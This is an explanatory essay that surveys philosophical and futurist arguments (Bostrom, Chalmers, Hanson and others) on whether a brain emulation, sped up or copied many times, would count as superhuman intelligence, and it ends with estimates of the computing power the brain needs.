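# Whether a functional copy of the human brain would be enough for superhuman intelligence

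## What would be copied, and what counts as superhuman

A functional copy of a human brain is a machine that carries out the same computation as the brain, whatever it is made of. Nobody has built one. If engineers made a perfect copy of an ordinary person's brain and ran it at the speed of the original, it would be only as clever as that person.

That much follows from the word "copy". It does not settle whether copying a brain would produce superhuman intelligence, because the simple case holds fixed several things that a builder could vary. The builder could copy a great mathematician instead, run the program faster, run ten thousand instances of it, or modify it far more freely than a surgeon can modify a living brain. The simple case also doesn't specify whom the machine must outperform to count as superhuman. And people often use "copying the brain" to describe quite different projects.

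### Three projects under one name

The most literal way to copy a brain is whole brain emulation, often called uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes it as scanning one person's brain in fine detail and turning the scan into software that behaves essentially as the brain did. In the report's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causes of those results.

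A footnote in their report precisely defines the difference between simulating and emulating a brain. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output. A rule *f* gives the brain's next state, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and a rule *g* gives its output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

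No model could reproduce a brain's behavior exactly over time. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which the smallest initial difference grows until the model's behavior is unrelated to the brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated chess player would then play games that the original might have played, though not the same games move for move. She would play at the same strength, which is what matters for a question about intelligence.

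The same report grades emulations by how much they preserve. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can learn, but it need not resemble any particular person. An "individual" emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned, so an emulated surgeon would start work as a surgeon. Most discussion of uploading concerns individual emulations.

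A different project is to reproduce the brain's general design and way of learning without any individual's memories. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, compares the result to a toddler. It could learn from experience but would have to be taught before it could do what an adult does. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, lists what such a machine needs: the right learning rules, an adequate initial architecture, a rich flow of sensory input, and powerful enough hardware.

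He thought sensory input would be easy to provide with cameras, microphones and touch sensors, while robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the machine act. He expected the hardware to come from ordinary progress in computers. He was also hopeful about finding the learning rules. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on either side of it are active together, without a teacher having to mark every answer. Hebbian learning would not be enough alone, and he supposed that the brain also uses at least some learning from reward, but that it may need as few as two or three rules in total.

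The initial architecture worried Bostrom more. Genes give a newborn's brain a structure, and neuroscientists did not know exactly what that structure was or how much of it a copy had to keep. If each mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, the approach might fail. Bostrom thought this unlikely because of evidence that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. But he acknowledged that people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. A builder would therefore have to get at least some of the inborn parts right.

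Other machines might match human performance without copying the brain at all. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, places the routes to general intelligence on a spectrum, with emulation at one end, designs that borrow loosely from the brain in between, and "completely unnatural techniques" such as the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI research at the other end. Humans may still be the standard for such a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten cognitive domains taken from a psychological theory of human ability. A program could meet this standard without working like a brain.

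The claim that a copy of a human brain has only human intelligence is close to a truism if the copy is an emulation of one adult. It is much less obvious if the copy reproduces the brain's learning method, because the result would also depend on how long the machine studied, what it studied and how large its builders made it. A machine that copies nothing might happen to reach human level, but no fact about brains explains why it should stop there.

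### Whom the machine has to beat

The most widely used threshold comes from Bostrom's 1998 paper. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they can do many things that no single person can. He argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A thousand emulated engineers working together as a firm would presumably not count either, however much they built. Yet Bostrom also allows that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers.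 The firm must therefore be excluded because its parts do not add up to one mind with a mind's range, not merely because it has many parts. That could be hard to judge for a tightly linked group of emulations.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows groups to count as superintelligent. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the book applies that term to a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. This standard includes what existing groups of people can do, not just the best human brain, so a group of copies would need to do far more than outperform one person.

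*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the idea that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, uses three levels where the 1998 paper has one. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is far more intelligent than any human, and he suggests the gap should be at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Under these definitions, a perfect emulation of a person of below-average intelligence would not count as AI.

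All this assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that very different systems can have more or less of. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and grants that many researchers reject it. He thinks the main arguments still hold if one instead compares particular capacities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning.

He also sets the baseline at current human intelligence and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems. Without a rule like this, the baseline would rise whenever people enhanced themselves, and a machine could stop counting as superhuman just because people had better implants.

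More recent definitions vary widely. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, sets the threshold for artificial superintelligence at a lead over the best humans at least twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. That gap is large, but much smaller than the one between a mouse and a physicist. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a system to be more capable than large organisations of people, rather than any individual. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to the phrase "human-level" because it does not specify which humans or which of their capabilities. Its book version describes a level of machine intelligence equal to that of large collections of top experts combined, which no human being has, and places superintelligence above that level.

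Whether a copied brain counts as superhuman depends largely on what it is compared with. An ordinary copy would match the average person at once. Only a copy of the best person would match the best person, and even that copy would not be ahead. One copy running at normal speed would be like one more member of staff when compared with a large organisation or humanity working together. Writers who say that a copy would be "nearly there" and writers who say that it would be "nowhere near" may be comparing the same machine with different rivals.

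### Whether a faster mind is a smarter one

Suppose now that the engineers run their ordinary person's emulation a thousand times faster, so that it does almost three years of thinking in a day. This would be what Bostrom in 1998 called weak superintelligence, an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. He reasoned that if processors double in speed every eighteen months, a human-level machine will think twice as fast after eighteen months even if nobody improves its software, and a few more doublings will make it weakly superintelligent. In a 2005 postscript he applied the term to uploads. An upload on a fast computer would at first be functionally identical to the original brain, but he still counts it as weakly superintelligent. It would become strongly superintelligent only if somebody enhanced its architecture until its abilities exceeded those of a human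 mind.

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already drawn this line in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, between "weak" and "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the weak kind, he imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free, so speed alone can be formidable. To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He leaves the question unanswered but clearly expects the answer to be no.

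Chalmers, by contrast, stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent, so a machine that becomes faster and changes in no other relevant respect has not become more intelligent. Fast emulations, or large clusters of them, might still create an AI+ much sooner than people could without them, but in his usage the AI+ would be the system they created. He does not regard emulation itself as an obviously "extendible" method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

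Applied to some particular machines, the two sets of definitions give these results:

| Machine | Bostrom's terms | Chalmers's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an average person, normal speed | Not superintelligent | AI |
| The same emulation, a thousand times faster | Weakly superintelligent | AI |
| Emulation of the most intelligent person alive, normal speed | Not superintelligent | AI, just short of AI+ |
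| An altered copy, slightly more intelligent than any human | Not yet superintelligent | AI+ |
| An altered copy, as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse | Strongly superintelligent | AI++ |

A fast emulation of an average person is the hard case to classify, even within the 1998 paper, which requires a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An average person with a great deal of time is not obviously smarter than the best physicist at physics, so "weak superintelligence" looks more like a separate category than a mild form of superintelligence as the paper defines it. When Bostrom restated the definition in 2009, he wrote that a superintelligence "vastly outperforms" the best human brains, a standard that is easier to meet through speed, at least when performance is timed. In the same essay he suggested that better architectures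 and learning algorithms may matter more than processing power. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Two people could agree on everything the fast emulation would do and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent, because they define the word differently. But the dispute is also partly factual, since it depends on how much of the difference between an ordinary mind and a great one the ordinary mind could make up by taking longer.

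### The assumption that the brain's work can be computed

These machines could run on a computer only if a computer can do what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom assume either that brain activity is Turing-computable, meaning that an idealised computer following step-by-step instructions could work it out, or that any uncomputable part makes no relevant difference to behaviour. The second alternative makes the assumption considerably weaker, because it allows a brain to contain uncomputable processes and still be emulated.

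The best-known dissenters make different objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols, the way classical AI programs did. The philosopher John Searle accepts for the sake of argument that a computer might emulate a brain, but denies that this alone would give the emulation a mind or any understanding.

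Chalmers replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that an artificial intelligence need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain may be a mechanical system. If it relies on special quantum processes, engineers can in principle build devices that use those processes too, and if it relies on networks below the level of symbols, they can build such networks. The reply to Dreyfus is strong, since an emulation simulates neurons and doesn't need to find rules in a person's thinking. The reply to Penrose preserves the possibility of an artificial brain, but one that needed exotic quantum hardware would not be ordinary software. Nobody could assume that it would run faster on next year's chips or that a second one would cost almost nothing, which are two of the main reasons to expect more from a copy than from its original. Bostrom assumes that quantum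 effects play no functional part in high-level brain modelling, and calls the contrary view implausible.

Chalmers replies to Searle that he believes a system that duplicated the brain's internal computation would also duplicate the mind, a view he defends separately. For the argument about superintelligence, he sets this question aside and stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs, and by dispositions to behave. A machine whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. If the three projects are judged only by outputs, an emulated brain is no more intelligent for reproducing the brain's internal workings, and a program that gave equally good answers without copying any of the brain would be exactly as intelligent.

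Chalmers does not entirely rule out one objection, that the brain may not be a mechanical system because something non-physical helps to produce behaviour and no machine can imitate its contribution. He sees little evidence for this.

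## The view that a faithful copy only equals its original

A philosopher who expects machines to become far more intelligent than people has also given a detailed argument that copying a brain would not, by itself, make them so. Chalmers reasons in three steps: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Brain emulation is a large part of his case for the first step. In the second, he finds that it is not enough. (The third concerns what AI+ systems would go on to build.)

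Each step has a rough date and holds only "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a general lack of interest. Chalmers is therefore predicting what people will become able to do, and he leaves open whether anything will stop them.

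### The emulation argument

His main argument for the first step runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. He bases the second premise on the claims that the smallest physical processes can be simulated as closely as desired and that simulating them is enough to emulate any machine. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation, in his sense, replicates the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

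That last premise is safe because it is modest. If all we know about a machine is that it behaves roughly like a human, we can conclude only that it is about as intelligent as a human.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article, and several of them attacked the emulation argument. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied in 2012 with a deliberately slow timetable, which he does not claim is science. He thinks that by 2100 researchers will probably be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well. He allows a second century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

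Other critics thought that an emulation would leave out something essential. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that the brain does not work by computation, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that the brain is inseparable from its environment. Chalmers answers Heylighen that engineers could simulate the body and the surrounding culture too, though this would take more computing power. If they succeeded, all three objections would show that nobody will make a working copy, but not whether such a copy could exceed its original.

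Chalmers had a second argument for the first step. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the question will live on such a planet. Chalmers took this worry seriously enough to rely mainly on emulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That is awkward, because by his own account emulation does not lead on to AI+.

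### From AI to AI+

Chalmers's argument for the second step turns on whether AI comes from an extendible method, one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". It runs:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produces AI will yield AI+.
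4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

He says that the second and third premises follow immediately from the definition, which leaves only the first in question. But the third needs a little more than the definition supplies. Somebody could improve a method enough to produce slightly above-average machines, which are still only AI, and then find no further improvement. The method would have yielded more intelligent systems, as the definition requires, but not AI+. How far a method has to extend to reach AI+ depends on how intelligent its first system was.

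The general reason for expecting extendibility is that, in computing, better products have soon made each new one obsolete. But some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible, and Chalmers's example is biological reproduction, which is how people currently make human-level intelligence. Parents cannot make their children geniuses by getting better at conceiving them. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, but ordinary reproduction has produced billions of human minds without giving anybody an easy way to produce superhuman ones.

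His other example is brain emulation. He argues that past a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems. He first writes cautiously that emulation is "not obviously extendible", but by the end of the paragraph he says more firmly that brain emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+", and that if it plays a role, some other path to AI+ will have to supplement it. The New Atlantis, reporting on one of his talks, gives only the firmer version, that neither reproduction nor emulation is an extendible method.

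### Where better copying stops helping

Suppose a laboratory makes a series of emulations of the same chess player, each from a better scan. The first gets so many connections wrong that it cannot play. A later one makes legal moves but overlooks simple threats. Once an emulation's errors are smaller than the noise in the player's brain, it plays at her strength, and a scanner with ten times the resolution would not improve its play. A faulty emulation might by chance play better than she does, in which case making it more faithful would make it play worse.

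Chalmers contrasts this with three other ways of making AI. If programmers write an AI directly, they can probably improve it in several respects, as they can almost every program. If they use machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm and let the system learn for longer. If they use artificial evolution, which breeds a population of programs by variation and selection, they can improve the selection procedure and run it for more generations. In each case the developers are trying to make a system perform well, and human performance is just one point on the scale. The developers of an emulation are trying to match a particular brain, and once they have matched it completely, they have nothing left to improve.

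Improving the emulation software is different from improving the emulated brain, so one can't assume that an emulation is as improvable as any other program just because it is a program. Engineers could make the software use less memory or run on cheaper chips without making the emulated person any cleverer. To make the person cleverer, they would have to change the emulated brain, which Chalmers counts as a different path.

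Chalmers is less strict with machine learning. A developer who replaces the learning algorithm also changes the system's design, yet Chalmers describes this as extending the method. Whether a method counts as extendible therefore depends largely on how we describe it. Scanning a brain and reproducing it is not an extendible method, but running a brain on a computer and adjusting it becomes one as soon as somebody knows a helpful adjustment. The first description is the right one for asking what a faithful copy can do, because an adjusted copy is no longer faithful, but it is a poor guide to what the owners of an emulation could do next.

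### How emulation could still lead to AI+

Chalmers himself names three things they could do:

- They could set fast or clustered emulations to work on creating AI+.
- They could modify the emulations to make them more intelligent.
- They could use brain simulations to learn how the brain and cognition work, and build AI+ from what they learned.

The copies have a different role in each case. In a research cluster, they are the engineers, and the AI+ they design might have nothing in common with a brain. A modified emulation would itself become the AI+. In the last case, the copy is an object of study and need not do any intellectual work. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a commentary that largely agrees with Chalmers, similarly lists "mind uploading", which begins with scanning a brain, together with "subsequent improvement" as one possible route to runaway machine intelligence.

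Chalmers's second step still holds because of these possibilities. It allows for a non-extendible method of producing AI, as long as that method soon leads to an extendible one, and he thinks emulation would greatly help people find one. He also thinks that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it.

An accurate emulation will behave as its original would, but it does not follow that anyone will use it to discover a better design, let alone within decades. That claim is plausible, but it is a forecast about research. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander was pessimistic about such research because he thought that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could reach human level without much theory, and that the theory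 could come later, since researchers could easily experiment on the emulation. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route so unlike human thinking that nobody would need the self-knowledge. His first point answers the objection for AI. For AI+, it is a reason to expect the theory to become easier to find, but Aleksander could accept that and still doubt that anyone will find it.

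### Whether the other methods are extendible

The contrast between emulation and other approaches holds only if the others can surpass human intelligence. Chalmers counts seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, and says that only three of them, including Plotnitsky and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, engaged his arguments in detail. Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that they would not have to, because intelligence already varies enormously within the ordinary class, from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein.

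The third was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who challenged extendibility directly. Awret reports that McDermott argued against all the methods Chalmers had called extendible, and that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber shared his doubts about direct programming. McDermott also argued that better hardware is not guaranteed, because breakthroughs in hardware design come in unpredictable jumps. This would make it hard to say when AI+ will arrive, but it is weaker evidence that AI+ will not arrive.

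McDermott (2012) presents the most ambitious version of his point in a separate report. His *Theorem (informal statement)* is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so Chalmers's second step would fail if the theorem applied. But McDermott's formal version of "extendible" requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size within a class of the hardest NP problems. No human genius can do this, so a machine could also be unable to do it and still be more intelligent than every human.

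McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that he only needs a method that can be extended by a small, finite amount, enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He also notes that McDermott allows for hundreds of AI+ systems. If so, the two disagree mainly about AI++, and McDermott can't be cited in support of the view that machines can't surpass a copied brain.

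The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued instead that if runaway machine intelligence is likely, then it has probably happened already, we are probably simulated, and our creators will probably destroy us before we can threaten them. Prinz is predicting a catastrophe, which is one of Chalmers's defeaters, and his argument has no bearing on whether emulation is extendible. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to anybody.

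*The Singularity, Again* describes a discussion in which the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks". An emulation would reproduce all the tricks without anybody having to sort through them, which is an advantage of copying. But someone who then wanted a more intelligent system might have to improve the tricks one at a time, and improving one might not help with the next.

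Chalmers gives another example, suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose we could train a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching includes training teachers, so the superteacher could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. We know how to train ordinary teachers, but it is not obvious that any simple extension of that training would produce a superteacher, and the limits of the pupils' brains may make each gain smaller than the last. Schooling seems to be another way of producing human-level ability that does not extend very far. An emulation could also go to school, and for much longer than a person could, but a faithful one would have the same limits as any other pupil with that brain.

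### Copying the most able person alive

Engineers who emulate a brain can choose whose brain to copy as well as how accurately to copy it. If they copy the most intelligent human, the copy will be exactly as intelligent as she is, so by definition it will fall just short of AI+. A more accurate scan would not raise the copy's intelligence above hers, and there is no more intelligent human to copy.

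Two contrived cases might seem to let a copy exceed its original. Engineers might save the emulation after a good night's sleep and restart it from that moment for every hard problem. It would then do better than the original does on an average day, though not better than she does on her best day. Or the original might die, leaving the copy more intelligent than any living human. Read literally, the definition of AI+ would then include the copy, although nothing about it had changed. Chalmers's fixed baseline avoids this result because her death does not alter it.

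The conclusion that a faithful copy only equals its original holds if only the copy's accuracy and the choice of brain vary, since neither can take an emulation past the best human. Speed and the number of copies are not limited in this way, and neither is design if engineers give up faithfulness.

### How much depends on leaving out speed

If speed counts towards intelligence at all, an emulation of the most intelligent person that runs a thousand times faster than she does would immediately be AI+, because it would match her in everything else. Only Chalmers's stipulation that speed is separate from intelligence rules this out.

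The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises one reason for the stipulation, from Walsh (2016), which is that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog illustrates the same point. But the dog fails because it cannot understand chess at all, so the example shows only that speed cannot supply a missing ability. If we keep to a single scale of intelligence, a copy of the best human already has every human intellectual ability at the highest human level, and the example doesn't show that speed would add nothing to those abilities.

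Hutter gives a subtler reason for distinguishing speed from intelligence. He asks whether the inhabitants of a virtual world would notice an intelligence explosion if everything in that world sped up at the same rate. Presumably they would not, since each of them would be as quick as before relative to the others. Chalmers replies that such a world would probably also contain processes that had not sped up, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. Both points seem right, because a fast copy has an advantage over slower people but not over equally fast copies.

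*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) defines "AI+" more strictly than Chalmers does, as something that nobody could obtain just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. No collection of faithful copies could qualify under this definition. Apart from the definition, Shanahan believes that human thinking has a built-in flaw, an inability to stop treating the self and the world as metaphysically separate. He thinks any artificial mind based on the human blueprint would inherit this flaw, and that more speed or more brains would not fix it. His evidence is that philosophers have never settled the mind–body problem, which is at most suggestive, and he grants that some remarkable individuals may have escaped the flaw. Chalmers remarks that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the philosophical views that Shanahan likes, and that by the same reasoning they might as well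 be dualists.

In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers argues that even if human intelligence is already close to the best that any algorithm can achieve, speed and population alone might still produce something very close to AI++, his term for superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and he judges that it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. This being would not have to be better designed than a human brain. In principle, it could consist of faithful emulations of the project's scientists, running about 158 million times faster than the originals.

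That is hard to reconcile with the claim that emulation alone will not suffice for AI+, unless "AI+" refers only to better algorithms. Chalmers more or less accepts this. He concedes to Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw, but suggests that we can still distinguish faster processing from better algorithms reasonably well. Which of them counts as an increase in intelligence he treats as a matter of stipulation. His 2010 conclusion therefore holds as a claim about design, because a faithful copy has no better algorithms than its original. It is much weaker as a claim about what copies could accomplish, although the Manhattan Project example favors the copies, since the project also had to build factories and produce plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up the reactors.

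## The view that a faster copy, or many copies, would already be superhuman

Chalmers separates speed from intelligence by stipulation, so other writers can count speed as part of intelligence, as Bostrom does when he calls a fast upload weakly superintelligent. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of brain emulations, emphasizes the number of copies more than their speed. An employer could train one emulation for a job and then copy it a million times. Neither speeding up an emulation nor copying it requires improving the brain's design.

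### Ten doublings of speed

Bostrom's route to a fast copy requires only better computers. At his rate of one doubling every eighteen months, a machine that starts at human speed runs 2^(*t*/1.5) times as fast after *t* years. That is 1,024 times as fast after 15 years and about a million times as fast after 30.

His 2014 book, in a passage reproduced by Milan (2024) in *On the potential of superfast minds*, says that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is roughly right. A four-hour afternoon at the lower speed equals about four and a half years without sleep, and an eight-hour day at the higher speed equals a little over 900 years.

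The doublings themselves are less certain. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom doubted that Moore's law, the rule of thumb behind the eighteen-month figure, could predict much beyond the next fifteen years. The ten doublings begin only once there is a copy to speed up, and none exists yet, so all ten fall outside the period for which he trusted the law.

More importantly, he noted in his postscript of 2000 that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would get its power from many processors working in parallel, not from much faster ones, and he proposed reading Moore's law as a claim about how much computing power a given sum buys. On that reading, after ten doublings the owner of a copy could buy 1,024 times as much computing power for the same money. She could certainly use it to run about a thousand copies. Whether she could run one copy a thousand times faster depends on how well the work of a single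 brain divides among processors.

### Whether the fast copy meets Bostrom's own definition

To meet Bostrom's definition, a fast copy would have to far outdo the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Suppose an emulation of a good physicist runs 1,000 times faster than her brain did. In conversation, she has nearly seventeen minutes to think for each second the other person speaks, so she can look things up, draft several replies and pick the best one. That would make up for a lot of ordinary awkwardness. She would gain even more in science, at least in theoretical work. Ten years of study would take her less than four days, and in a year she could spend the equivalent of ten years on each of a hundred subjects.

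No human has ever had that range, which is probably the best reason to think speed alone could satisfy the definition. But she would have to keep learning for a thousand years. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible as experience adapts them to particular circumstances, and he thinks emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries because younger ones would outcompete them. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries last about 110 days. In that time the physicist would master about thirty subjects instead of a hundred. Her owner could then restart her from the state he saved at the beginning, but she would know none of the thirty. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain would reach the same age in under three hours, well before it finished its thousand years of work.

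Her general wisdom would gain the least from thinking faster. Much of it comes from seeing how things turn out, such as a friend's marriage or a new law, and those would take just as long.

The case is harder to make for a copy of an average person. But unlike Vinge's sped-up dog, such a copy could often recognise a good idea that it could not have had itself, just as a mathematics student can follow a proof she would never have found. Because it could check answers, it could also search for them by trying candidates, and a faster copy could try more of them.

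Extra speed can make up for a lack of talent on short problems and still fail badly on long ones. Suppose a proof needs twenty steps, and a student sees ten plausible ways to continue at each step but can't tell until the end whether an approach has worked. She has 10^20 sequences to try, and thinking 1,000 times faster lets her search only three steps deeper in the same time. A great mathematician might see only two plausible continuations at each step, which leaves about a million sequences. Consistent with this, Hanson expects emulations to show off more by talking cleverly than by talking fast, because speed would be easy to buy.

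### The case for copies

As Bostrom points out, each new copy of a digital mind begins with everything its predecessors had learned. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares copying a digital mind with raising a child. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and American parents spend on average between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years. Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

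Employers could therefore train one worker far more carefully than anyone is trained now, since they would spread the expense over all the copies. Hanson expects them to want a lot of variation among trainees but hardly any among workers, presumably because they can train many copies in different ways and then copy the best one. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a controlled experiment in which thousands or millions of copies of one emulation go through different kinds of schooling, and the best performers become the template for the next round.

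Employers would also choose whom to copy. Hanson forecasts that most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, and that emulations would be about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists are today. No human economy has ever consisted almost entirely of people at that level, even though none of the copies need be more able than the best human.

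Shulman also suggests restarting an emulation from its most alert state, with a fresh copy for each short job. People spend much of their time tired, distracted, bored or asleep, so he thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but notes that they give up the chance to learn from their work.

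The copies would also have to work together. Sotala explains that large groups of self-interested people do this badly because each member benefits from the common effort whether or not he contributes, and so has a reason to leave the work to others. Shulman thinks that copies could avoid this problem by forming a "superorganism", a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. They would start with the same loyalties, which their owner could test exhaustively, and each would agree to be deleted before its experiences changed those loyalties. He gives the example of a war in which a surprise attack destroys the enemy but the enemy's retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Self-interested attackers would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism would see the losses as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions because it could replace its dead from saved copies.

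Hanson was not persuaded. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he grants that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. Organisms and firms enforce loyalty within small units, but species and nations achieve much less of it. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains more easily. He also argues that a group that always returns to one saved version may innovate much less, because copies adapt to their different tasks and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Sotala concedes that uploads might cooperate no better than people do, and that easy copying might then hurt them by driving down their wages.

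This dispute affects how large a group of copies could usefully become more than whether a group of ordinary size would work. Human firms get a lot done with employees who would rather be doing something else, and a firm of copies could use the same kinds of contracts and management.

Whether faster or more numerous copies would amount to a superintelligence depends on the scale. A few thousand extra experts would not meet the bar that Bostrom's 2014 book sets for a collective superintelligence, but Hanson's society might. He expects its economy to double every few weeks, and even doubling once a month would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. He argues that faster thinking should add little to this growth, which would come mainly from factories producing workers as fast as they produce other kinds of capital. But output is an imperfect measure of intelligence, because an economy can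 also grow by doing more of the same.

A faster mind and a group of minds suit different tasks. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. The same summary suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, except where the group's members bring different knowledge and approaches.

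### How many copies the hardware would run

Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power is roughly 10^17 operations a second. He multiplies about 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. His lower estimate, 10^14, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated how much computing a robot needs to detect edges as the retina does and scaled the result up to the whole brain. To run a brain at the lower figure, engineers would have to replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with something simpler that does the same job. Bostrom warns that they might not find these replacements until they have a whole brain running.

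His 2005 postscript adds a much higher figure. The Blue Brain project, which set out to model a column of 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail, planned to use 22.8 × 10^12 operations a second, and he gives about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain at that level of detail. (Scaling up by his own count of 10^11 neurons would give ten times as much.)

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the answer. One method, based on how much information the brain moves around, gave very preliminary estimates of 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. He concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

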